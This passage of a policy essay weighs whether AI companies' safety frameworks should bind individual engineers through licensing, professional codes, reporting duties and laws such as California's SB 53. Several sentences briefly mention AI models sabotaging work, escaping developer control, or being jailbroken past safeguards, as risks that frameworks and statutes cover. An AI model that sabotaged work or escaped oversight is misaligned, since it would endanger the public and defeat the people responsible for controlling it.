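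A jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a whole industry has been careless, but in a malpractice case it has to respect the customary practice that expert witnesses describe. That protects a careful engineer from being judged in hindsight, but it also means that skipping a safety test is not malpractice if hardly anyone runs it. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and no engineer's insurance would cover a biological attack. For risks on that scale, liability would be useful mainly as something an engineer could cite beforehand when declining to sign.

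In *AI Malpractice*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) would delay the malpractice standard and favours strict liability for now, which makes a defendant pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Later, courts could apply the malpractice standard to questions that call for judgement and on which experts disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where experts can agree on a baseline. Sharma replies that unsettled standards are a reason to create a profession, because doing so would force engineers to settle them. Both may be right about different parts of the work. Deciding whether a model has crossed a research threshold takes judgement, but no one needs a special standard to see that a compulsory evaluation is unfinished.

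Sharma would exempt research laboratories and open-source communities, arguing that their members are not building products for the public. The board would have to interpret that exemption carefully at an AI company, because the safety frameworks also cover research and internal use. A licence limited to work on commercial releases would miss some of the decisions the frameworks were written to control.

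Licensing can serve the people who already hold licences better than it serves the public. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma acknowledges that licensing boards have kept competitors out and often failed to discipline their own members. She recommends proper funding, open disciplinary proceedings and enough outside members to balance the practitioners. She would also let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), was not sure that licensing was feasible yet.

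### Registers and professional norms

BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is the United Kingdom's professional body for information technology and has around 70,000 members. It has campaigned for everyone in a high-stakes technology role, particularly in AI, to be a registered professional who meets independent standards of ethics, accountability and competence. Chief executives and board members, including those with no technical background, would share the accountability, and staff would have protected routes for reporting unethical instructions. ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors* quotes a BCS spokesman who wanted "sanctions with teeth".

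BCS surveyed its UK members in August 2023 and received 1,304 replies. About 19% had faced an ethical challenge at work in the previous year. Of those who answered a question about employer support, 41% said they had received none. Of that group, 13% reported threats of dismissal, disciplinary action or leaving their roles, or about one in twenty of all who answered the question. One respondent said their employer had "threatened my job if I did it again". The respondents chose to take part and worked across the IT industry, so the figures can't be applied to frontier AI companies. They do suggest that the developers who approached Strümke and her colleagues were not just unusually anxious.

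Registration appears to be popular. BCS commissioned a YouGov poll in 2025 which found that 82% of respondents wanted IT professionals in high-impact AI roles to be registered and held to independent standards, according to Global Government Forum's *UK public sector IT professionals should be held to same high standards* (2025). Markson's *Public want higher professional standards for government IT staff* (2025) reports that the poll had 2,202 responses. BCS has an interest in the result because it registers professionals, and it is easy to tell a pollster that standards are good. Registers specifically for AI practitioners already exist, including one that the Institute of Science and Technology (IST) launched in October 2023. But engineers do not have to join a register to work at an AI company, so an employer can still turn to people who have not accepted the code.

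The political philosopher Rob Reich puts more weight on reputation. In Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022), he compares AI science to a "late-stage teenager" that has discovered its powers before learning to control them. He points to biomedical researchers as a model. They adopted a moratorium on using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to edit human eggs, sperm or embryos. When a researcher edited embryos anyway, conferences withdrew their invitations, journals refused his papers and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich doubts that anyone could name an AI scientist whose colleagues had shunned him over a model. He wants prominent researchers to speak up for shared norms, alongside review boards and outside auditors. He thinks a code at one company achieves little because it does nothing about bad practice elsewhere.

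The CRISPR case shows that a research community can agree on a limit and punish someone who ignores it. But the moratorium did not prevent the experiment, and a government imposed the prison sentence. Exclusion from journals and conferences is a heavy penalty for an academic, but less so for an engineer whose employer pays her well and publishes little of her work. An oath on its own would put still less pressure on her. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath" and likens the ceremony to a medical student putting on a white coat. But new doctors who recite an oath at such a ceremony are also joining a profession that can take away their licences.

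### From a company's framework to a personal duty

None of these proposals explains how a company's safety framework could become a duty of its staff. The practice of older professions suggests four steps: a professional body adopts minimum terms, staff accept them when they register, somebody independent hears complaints, and the body imposes sanctions.

The professional body could write a short code on how registrants should treat whatever framework their employer has published. It could not adopt the companies' frameworks as the code, because they define dangerous capabilities differently and each company can rewrite its own. For example, a registrant would not approve a model for its next stage while an evaluation required by the published framework was unfinished, unless the responsible officer had recorded an exception with reasons. She would not misstate results to the people deciding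 on a release, and she would not remove a required safeguard without authority.

A code limited to such terms would leave a loophole, because a company could delete the evaluation from its framework the day before it was due. The body would therefore need its own minimum, such as a list of dangers that every developer must test for before release, and would have to keep it current. Six years of expert consultation might suit a psychiatric manual, but it would be too slow here, since Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in less than three years. Strümke and colleagues warn that large technology companies could "support" a professional body in order to shape its code, or that rival bodies could publish conflicting codes.

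Registration would make the duty personal. It would also fill the gap in Davis's account of why codes bind, since someone who signs a register has expressly promised to follow its code. Deciding who must sign is difficult. Strümke and colleagues foresee companies claiming that their employees are not AI developers. Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman, writing in the Law Gazette, would regulate people by what they do, whatever their job title or degree, as the British financial services industry does. They would cover any "individual who develops AI systems in the course of business", which means anyone paid to do it.

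That definition is too broad for duties based on safety frameworks, since it would cover someone building a film recommendation system. A narrower register could cover people who run required evaluations, maintain required safeguards or approve a model's move to the next stage. Everyone in those posts would have to join. If only two of the five people who could do a task were registered and refused with probability 0.9, while the other three refused with probability 0.3, the chance that all five would refuse and block the task would be about 2%. The law could make registration compulsory, or companies could promise to give these tasks only to registered staff, though they could later withdraw that promise.

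Complaints need to go to people who do not work for the company concerned. The engineer with the unfinished evaluation could then cite an outside interpretation of the framework, as well as her own, when she disagrees with the company. A professional body could also issue an interpretation, perhaps quickly and in confidence, while the release was still pending. It would need access to the evidence, and so would an engineer defending herself against a complaint. Her defence might depend on internal test results that her contract forbids her to disclose, so the company or the law would have to permit the disclosure.

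Discipline may be harder to organise in AI than in medicine. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that AI designers are concentrated in a few places, often have little contact with the public and have reasons to work in secret. Patients can complain about a doctor, but the public will rarely know that a company omitted an evaluation. Most complaints would have to come from colleagues, who might be friends of the accused or own shares in the company.

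The sanctions could follow the medical pattern that Sharma describes, from censure, fines and further training to restrictions on someone's work, suspension and loss of the licence. Expulsion from a voluntary register would hurt only if employers cared about it. A licence required by law would affect the employer's calculation much more. A manager could no longer promise an engineer that the company would look after her if she signed, because it could pay her fine but could not restore her right to work in the field.

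### Refusing, reporting and certifying

A code could impose duties to refuse, to report and to certify, which require different amounts of knowledge and power. A duty to refuse applies to a person's own work, while a duty to report applies to what she learns about other people's work. A duty to certify requires her to sign a statement, such as that the required tests are complete, and to be held responsible if it is false.

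| Duty | What the person must know | Who should carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to take a step that plainly breaches the code | What the instruction is and which rule it would break | Everyone on the register |
| Report a suspected breach to a designated body | Enough for a reasonable suspicion | Everyone on the register, including managers |
| Certify that checks are complete and results accurate | The underlying evidence | Team leaders for their own areas, and one named senior person for the whole release |

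源 (Yuen), a former president of the Hong Kong Institution of Engineers, proposes a new qualification for AI engineers in Hong Kong in a newspaper column, *源途有你｜建構「AI工程師」資格體系 破除單一學科門檻限制*. Yuen would require these engineers to refuse any project that harms human welfare or violates humanity's shared values, and to report serious ethical crises and high risks. The qualification would have three levels. Engineers at the lowest level would assist on projects, those at the second could lead them after at least three years' experience, and the highest would require at least eight years. The reporting duty could work if it were defined a little more precisely. The duty to refuse has the same fault as the Hippocratic oath in Pierce's case, since two sincere engineers could easily disagree about whether a project harms human welfare.

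A duty to report goes further than Anthropic's present policy, which allows staff to report a breach but doesn't require them to. Someone with a duty can tell her colleagues that she had no choice, which may make reporting seem less disloyal. But she also becomes liable for staying silent, so it would be unfair to impose the duty without protecting her from retaliation. The threshold for reporting also matters, because if staff had to report every disagreement about risk, the body receiving the reports would get more than it could read, and the serious ones would be harder to find.

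The case for certification draws on engineering. In 1981 a walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. In Sharma's account, an engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change to a part he was not managing, assuming that the engineer in charge of it would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, holding that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, making whoever gives final approval responsible for everything from the choice of data to the tests for misuse.

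Making one person responsible for a release would prevent a large team from sharing responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable. But one person can't check all the work behind a frontier model. She would have to rely on signed statements from the people who ran the evaluations and secured the model, and it would be fair to discipline her for relying on a statement she had reason to doubt. She would also need the power to delay the release, because otherwise her employer could blame her for a risk she had no control over.

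This leads to an objection to the whole scheme, that only senior staff know enough to be held responsible. A junior engineer sees a small part of the project and may not know which other safeguards are in place or why an executive considers the remaining risk acceptable. Even METR drew on a private version of Anthropic's risk report for its review. It would be unjust to discipline the engineer for misjudging the risk of an entire release.

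The objection holds for certifying a whole release but is much weaker against the other duties. The person running an evaluation may be the first to know that it is unfinished, and she doesn't need a theory of catastrophic risk to know that calling it "complete" is false. Turner and Goodman note in the Law Gazette that even the most junior lawyer is encouraged to question a superior when something seems wrong. Kalman, the pharmacist, needed to know only the staffing rule and his employer's holiday plan.

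Seniority doesn't guarantee knowledge. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports well beyond its executives, and BCS is worried about leaders who make decisions about AI without understanding it. But senior people reliably have power, which is a good reason to give them heavier duties. A chief executive who is not on the professional register can overrule an engineer who refuses, and the professional body can do nothing to him. A professional scheme would therefore have to register the executives who approve releases, so that it could discipline them as well as the people who carry out their decisions.

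## The case for leaving frameworks non-binding on staff

Someone can want AI companies to make strict safety commitments and still think those commitments should not bind staff. AI development may lack the institutions that make a doctor's duties workable, and its safety rules change so often that disciplining people for breaking them could be unfair. Companies might also use personal duties to blame junior staff, and competitors might use them as cover for an illegal agreement. Most of these arguments were first made about other things, such as ethical principles or price rules, so applying them to AI staff takes some inference.

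### Whether AI development resembles medicine

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that AI development lacks four things that make principles work in medicine: common aims, a long professional history, proven methods of turning principles into decisions, and penalties for people who ignore them. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that many closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics (respecting patients' choices, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly). Mittelstadt considered this resemblance misleading. He was writing before any company had published a safety framework, but his comparison applies to any plan to give AI staff duties like a doctor's.

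Doctors disagree about what health is, but they all aim to promote their patients' health. The law reinforces this aim with fiduciary duties, which oblige a person to put someone else's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, because the people who pay for a system, use it and live with its effects may want different things. In Mittelstadt's view, companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders.

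Safety frameworks have since set a narrower aim. Two developers who disagree about whether a hiring tool is fair can still agree that a chatbot should not help a novice make a biological weapon. But public safety does not take priority in AI development the way the patient does in medicine. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. A doctor also weighs benefits against risks, but both usually fall on the same patient, who can refuse the treatment.

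Engineering is a better comparison on this point, because engineers have no patients either. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, quotes the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, under which members must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". They owe this duty regardless of who pays them. A profession therefore doesn't need patients if its members agree to put the public first.

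Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and told doctors to do patients as much good and as little harm as possible. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi doctors' experiments, and American research rules of the 1970s followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines with different customs. Mittelstadt found the codes of the two largest computing associations short and theoretical, and he thought better ones would be hard to write, partly because no single person fully understands a large system or can predict what it will do.

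AI companies have since begun to build up a history, including Anthropic's review of its first-year lapses and METR's published disagreement with the company's risk report. But this history is about companies and includes almost nothing about what an individual engineer should have done. Waiting for more history before writing a code would not help much. The American Medical Association wrote its first code a century before Nuremberg, which gave later generations something to revise.

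Methods have changed the most since 2019. Mittelstadt pointed out that words such as "fair" and "dignity" hide real disagreements, which emerge only when somebody has to turn those words into a design requirement. Hospitals have ethics committees and professional boards to settle such questions case by case. A safety framework settles some of them in advance. Anthropic turned a general wish to avoid harm into a specific worry about people with undergraduate science degrees making weapons, and then into filters that it switched on in May 2025. But these methods are still far from proven, and Anthropic concedes that the science of evaluating models is not developed enough to give conclusive answers.

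Several governments have started to require companies by law to have frameworks, but accountability has hardly changed for individual engineers, who still need no licence.

Mittelstadt suggested licensing the people who build high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. His comparison is a strong argument against publishing a code without boards and procedures to support it, but it counts against binding duties only until someone builds those institutions.

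### Rules that need frequent revision

Rules about testing AI models can go out of date in a few months, unlike the rule that a doctor must get consent before experimenting on a patient. Anthropic put five editions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and in the first it gave up its best-known promise.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic made a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a higher level. If Anthropic could not apply the third level immediately, it would look for stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as using a weaker model for requests in a dangerous field. If the stopgaps failed, it would withdraw the model or, where the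 problem was security, delete its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). It would also pause training any equally capable successor until the required security was in place.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

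Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model became a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. It now promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its serious rivals are demonstrably careful. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it is well ahead.

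Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", a remark quoted by Futurism. The company had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, especially as more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended. Such ambiguous evidence was unlikely to persuade governments that were more interested in competitiveness.

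Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post expressing his own views. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have done the company enormous damage, and he felt great pressure to find that it hadn't crossed one. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. But if risk assessors feel that pressure when their employer's business is at stake, they might feel more of it when they could lose their own licences.

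Critics have some reason to be suspicious of the rewrite's timing. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, the company dropped the threshold. However, it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the old policy had not strictly required.

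GovAI's researchers worried that Anthropic had made a dangerous release more likely by dropping its commitment to pause. A company that has promised to pause attracts public scrutiny if it breaks the promise and sends a credible warning if it keeps it. A risk report that admits the danger but defends the release would be less effective at prompting scrutiny or warning the public. The researchers also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises with little downside, such as requiring the board's approval for the most capable models. But they came to support most of the rewrite, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred honesty to a commitment the company would not keep.

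Karnofsky also gives evidence that a framework can influence staff without binding them professionally. Defending models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) needed help from busy people in many departments, and he credits the policy with getting them to cooperate. He thinks it worked mainly because everyone knew the company's leaders supported a public goal. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to keep the new goals effective. A framework can therefore affect an engineer's career without any professional code, but only in the direction her managers choose. Karnofsky is well informed but not neutral, since he helped design both the idea and the revision.

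The best reply to the argument from unsettled science is that a rule can be binding and still change. Doctors' codes have changed many times, and each doctor answers to the edition in force when she acts. Ambiguity is a more serious problem than revision. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework defined the research threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling the rate of AI progress, and others could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of AI progress. If a professional body had disciplined an engineer in March for choosing the wrong reading, she would have had strong grounds to object, because the text supported both.

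Professional duties limited to simpler acts, such as reporting test results honestly, would avoid this problem. Karnofsky criticizes promises to stop development or to meet unrealistic security targets, and his criticisms give no reason to let staff misreport a test. A personal duty of honesty would even work against the pressure he describes.

### Promises an employer can delete

In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Mittelstadt wrote the following year that the protests gave some cause for hope. Google removed the promise in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The new principles refer more generally to human oversight, international law and human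 rights.

If Google's AI principles had bound its staff as a professional duty, an engineer who refused a manager's request to work on a targeting system in January 2025 would have been acting on that duty. By March, after Google had deleted its promise not to build weapons, the same refusal would have been a conscientious objection, even though neither the weapon nor her reasons had changed. A company has the strongest motive to delete a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is also when its staff are most likely to need it.

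An employer's power to write the duty could also hurt objectors. If staff must follow whatever document the company currently publishes, the company could add a clause requiring them to support lawful defence work. An engineer who refused would then breach her professional duty. She would be better off without the duty, since her employer could still dismiss her but could not also call her unprofessional.

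All this is a strong objection to letting the employer write the duty, but not to binding duties as such. Hospitals do not write the American Medical Association's code, so they cannot release their doctors from it. If an independent body had prohibited its members from building AI weapons, Google could have changed its own principles, but members on its staff would still have been bound by the prohibition.

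An independent body probably would not have adopted Google's promise, though. Engineers disagree deeply about weapons, and many think defending a democracy is honourable work. A body that took one side would lose members who took the other, or would bind them to a view they reject. It could more easily agree on rules about honest testing, or on a ban that nearly everyone accepts. An independent body would protect those rules better than an employer could, but people who object to military work would probably need another kind of protection. Some staff at Google DeepMind have since turned to a union campaign.

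An independent body could also limit how quickly an employer's changes take effect. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the public may get no warning. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but it has since allowed itself to publish them on the same day. A professional code could continue to hold staff to a deleted test for any model already under evaluation, or for 90 days after the company announced the change. This rule would sometimes delay sensible revisions, so the body would need a quick way to approve urgent ones. The rule would at least prevent a manager from abolishing a test because it was about to produce an inconvenient result.

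### Blame for junior staff and vaguer promises

Suppose a company's executives allow six weeks for tests that need eight. On the last day, an engineer signs a statement that the tests are complete, and the model later causes serious harm. Investigators find her false statement immediately. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for the unrealistic schedule, because several executives agreed to it and none of them told her to lie. The company dismisses her and a professional body strikes her off, but the executives still give the next engineer only six weeks.

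Mittelstadt warned that ethics codes aimed at professionals "conveniently" drew attention to unethical individuals and away from the organisations and business models behind them. He also thought investigators could rarely trace a fault in a large AI system to a single decision. When they do blame an individual, it may just be the person whose work left the clearest record.

A well-designed duty can also move blame upwards. Under the engineering society's code that O'Keefe quotes, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. An AI engineer with a similar duty would have a reason to send the six-week schedule in writing to the executive responsible. If he then ordered the release, his name would be on the record. The code would have to treat her duty as fulfilled once she had refused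 to sign and reported the problem, whatever the company did next.

The society's ethics board has also applied its code to specific acts. In 2008 it decided that an engineer could not remove emergency exit lights from a building's specifications to satisfy a supervisor who wanted to save money. In 2015 it decided that a computer engineer could not write a program that would understate the pollution from power generators. The board judged only what the engineers did, and its opinions have no effect on a supervisor outside the profession. If AI executives stayed outside the scheme, Mittelstadt's criticism would be largely right.

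Personal liability could also make companies promise less. Suppose a framework requires a particular test before every release, and the test proves impractical for one release in ten. If the problems are independent, the chance of at least one breach over twelve releases is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. A company might accept that risk if the only consequence were an embarrassing disclosure in a report. If each breach could end an employee's career, the company's lawyers would probably replace the named test with "appropriate testing", and its engineers might support the change.

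Karnofsky provides some evidence that people respond this way. He says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had foreseen how critics would treat later changes. He had only a loss of reputation in mind, and staff who faced professional discipline would presumably want modest promises even more. If the code enforces whatever each company has published, the company with the least demanding framework would also expose its staff to the least risk and might find it easier to recruit them.

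But promises can become vaguer even when staff are not bound by them. Anthropic stopped listing the exact safeguards it would need at higher capability levels, although no engineer's licence was at stake. If a professional body set its own minimum, companies would gain less from having a framework that promises little. If the code also allowed recorded exceptions, the 72% would be the chance of at least one exception rather than at least one breach. The body would have to watch how often companies used these exceptions, since executives could make a required test optional by excusing it every time.

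### When a shared rule restrains competition

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal whatever reasons the parties give. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Professions get no general exemption. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a minimum price list for lawyers' work, but added in a footnote that a profession's public service might sometimes justify different treatment.

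The engineers' society tested that footnote in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Its code barred members from bidding against one another on price. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would produce deceptively low bids, which would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that the ban was illegal price-fixing. It refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because exempting dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

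The court has rejected the claim that a profession may suppress competition because competition is dangerous, which is awkward for anyone who wants a professional code to stop AI companies from racing one another. O'Keefe notes that the engineers' defence closely resembles the argument that competition in AI leads companies to spend too little on safety. Strümke and colleagues hope that a shared code will prevent any company from getting ahead by hiring people to do unethical work, but a lawyer defending that code would have to word this aim carefully.

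The decision still left room for ethical rules that "regulate and promote" competition, and the court accepted that a code may deal with professional deception. In 1986 a group of dentists lost a case over their agreement not to send X-rays to insurers, which they had defended as protecting patients' care. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), by contrast, the Supreme Court required a full rule-of-reason analysis of a dental association's limits on advertising low prices. Patients know much less than dentists about the quality of treatment, so rules against misleading advertisements might help the market work. In another case the court said that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and people with a financial interest cannot bias them.

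O'Keefe infers that a code against building unsafe AI could plausibly qualify for the rule of reason. The code would have to come from a professional body, have no direct effect on prices or output, and correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge whether a system is safe. He does not claim that the code would survive the analysis. When chiropractors challenged the American Medical Association's rule against associating with them, the association won the right to a rule-of-reason analysis in 1983 but eventually lost the case.

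The benefits also have to reach customers. This requirement fits catastrophic risk poorly, because the victims of a biological attack may never have bought anything from the AI company. A code's defenders would have to emphasise that customers cannot check a company's safety tests, even if the defenders' real concern was for everyone else. O'Keefe suggests that engineers would have an advantage in court because they arguably gain nothing financially from such a code. That may be too optimistic for AI staff who own shares in their employers, especially if the code makes it harder for new companies to compete.

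The risk depends heavily on what the code requires. No court has ruled on a code for AI engineers, so the following points are inferences from cases about other professions.

| Rule | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not report an unfinished test as complete | Low | It prevents deception and leaves companies free to compete |
| Do not approve a release before completing minimum tests set by independent experts | Moderate | It resembles a safety standard, but may delay products or burden small companies |
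| Do not work on models above a stated level of capability | High | It limits what companies can sell, mainly for the benefit of people who are not their customers |
| Do not work for a company that undercuts an agreed price | Very high | It fixes prices |

Antitrust law is therefore a reason to write a narrow code and keep companies from controlling it, but it gives little support to the view that staff should have no professional duties. O'Keefe knew of only one antitrust challenge to an engineering society's ethical rules, the 1978 case. The danger is greater if companies act together. One developer can decide to give safety work only to registered engineers, but if several agree to do so, an engineer or a smaller rival could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Even a weak lawsuit could ruin a new professional body, because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Congress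 could remove most of this risk by making registration mandatory, since companies obeying a statute would not need to agree on anything with their competitors.

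## The case for binding the company by law instead of its staff

A legislature could put the duty to follow a safety framework on the company instead of on its AI staff. The company sets the timetable, pays for the tests and decides when to release a model, so on this view it should answer for a release that breaks the rules. Engineers would have no professional duty to refuse, but the law would protect them if they reported what they had seen.

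Binding the company by law avoids some problems with professional duties. A professional body can discipline an engineer who falsely certifies a rushed test much more easily than it can discipline the executives who set the schedule. An official can fine the company without working out which executive caused the problem. Finding a more obliging engineer to sign doesn't help the company either, because it has still broken the law.

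Reporting also needs fewer brave people than refusing does. If any one of five people could do a task, it is blocked only when all five refuse, which will almost never happen if each independently has a 30% chance of refusing. But one report is enough, so if each independently has a 30% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Even if each person's chance is only 10%, it is 41%.

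These figures make reporting look slightly more effective than it is. Five colleagues who know about the same breach may each assume that somebody else has reported it. A report also doesn't stop the work, as a unanimous refusal would. The official who receives it needs the power and the will to act.

### What California makes a company do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, together with their affiliates.

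A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework for catastrophic risk. Among other things, it must describe how it defines capability thresholds, reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, involves outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

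The words "comply with" matter most, because without them a company that published a framework and ignored it would have broken a promise but no law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding.

But the company still writes the commitments. SB 53 requires it to describe its approach to thresholds but doesn't set any, so a company with a vague framework can comply easily. It can also materially change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google would have met a rule like that when it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, since its executives gave reasons.

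Companies also have some choice about which document they are legally required to follow, since some, like OpenAI, keep a voluntary framework alongside the one they write for the law. Skipping a test that appears only in the voluntary framework may not breach the duty to comply, but SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. Judging by the wording, a company could be liable for claiming to follow its voluntary framework when it knew it did not. The prohibition does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith.

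Breaching a framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company in the large category. That fine alone seems very unlikely to persuade a company to delay an important release by two weeks. Fines would add up faster if the Attorney General could treat every missing test as a separate violation, but the statute doesn't specify how to count violations. A company might worry more about the publicity of being sued by the state.

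Members of the public cannot enforce a framework themselves. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. That would add a second source of pressure, although nobody can sue for damages until someone has been hurt.

It is not entirely clear which companies the heaviest duties cover. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI, a group that researches AI law, counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer in January 2026. Kodama and Chen, writing the same week, also treat Google, Anthropic and xAI as subject to the Californian and European rules. The answer depends partly on how much computing power went into each model, which companies often don't disclose.

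### Who can report a breach

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which is older than SB 53 and applies across industries, protects any employee who reports an employer for breaking the law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the employer has violated a statute or regulation, and can report it to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to correct the problem. Because SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to breach its own framework, this protection now covers any of its employees who report such a breach. LawAI considers this widening of what staff can report SB 53's major success. For the first time, the law protects an engineer from retaliation if she tells the Attorney General that her employer's public account of its safety framework is false.

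SB 53 protects a smaller group, "covered employees", when they report a danger, even if nobody has broken a law. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing death after its developer loses control of it. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report the danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the company can't use a contract to stop them.

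The size of this group is unclear. LawAI notes that critical safety incidents include model theft that results in loss of property, so anyone working on information security might qualify. On a narrow reading, the group would include only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The engineer asked to approve a release would probably qualify if she also ran evaluations, but might not if she only checked that the software worked.

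The bar for reporting a danger is also high. LawAI observes that the definition seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths as too small, and that it is extremely difficult to predict the exact harm from a new kind of risk. The definition may also exclude hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents, or a huge cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model, because the attack has to happen without meaningful human oversight. AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, but neither rule protects them unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees.

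An employee who does qualify has a fairly strong position in court. She must show that her report was a contributing factor in, say, her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant a temporary order protecting a covered employee while her case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The state's fine for retaliation is small, at most $10,000, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

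LawAI is also unsure what officials can do with these reports. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company creates a danger without breaking the law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make those companies change their behaviour. A covered employee could therefore warn the state that a model was dangerous and keep her job, but the company could still release the model on schedule.

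### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and faster reporting of safety incidents. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

New York's general whistleblower law may matter more to staff than the RAISE Act does. LawAI says the general law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects people who report a danger to the public even if no law has been broken. Significant harm to one person can be enough, so an engineer in New York would not have to predict 50 casualties to be protected when she reports a danger.

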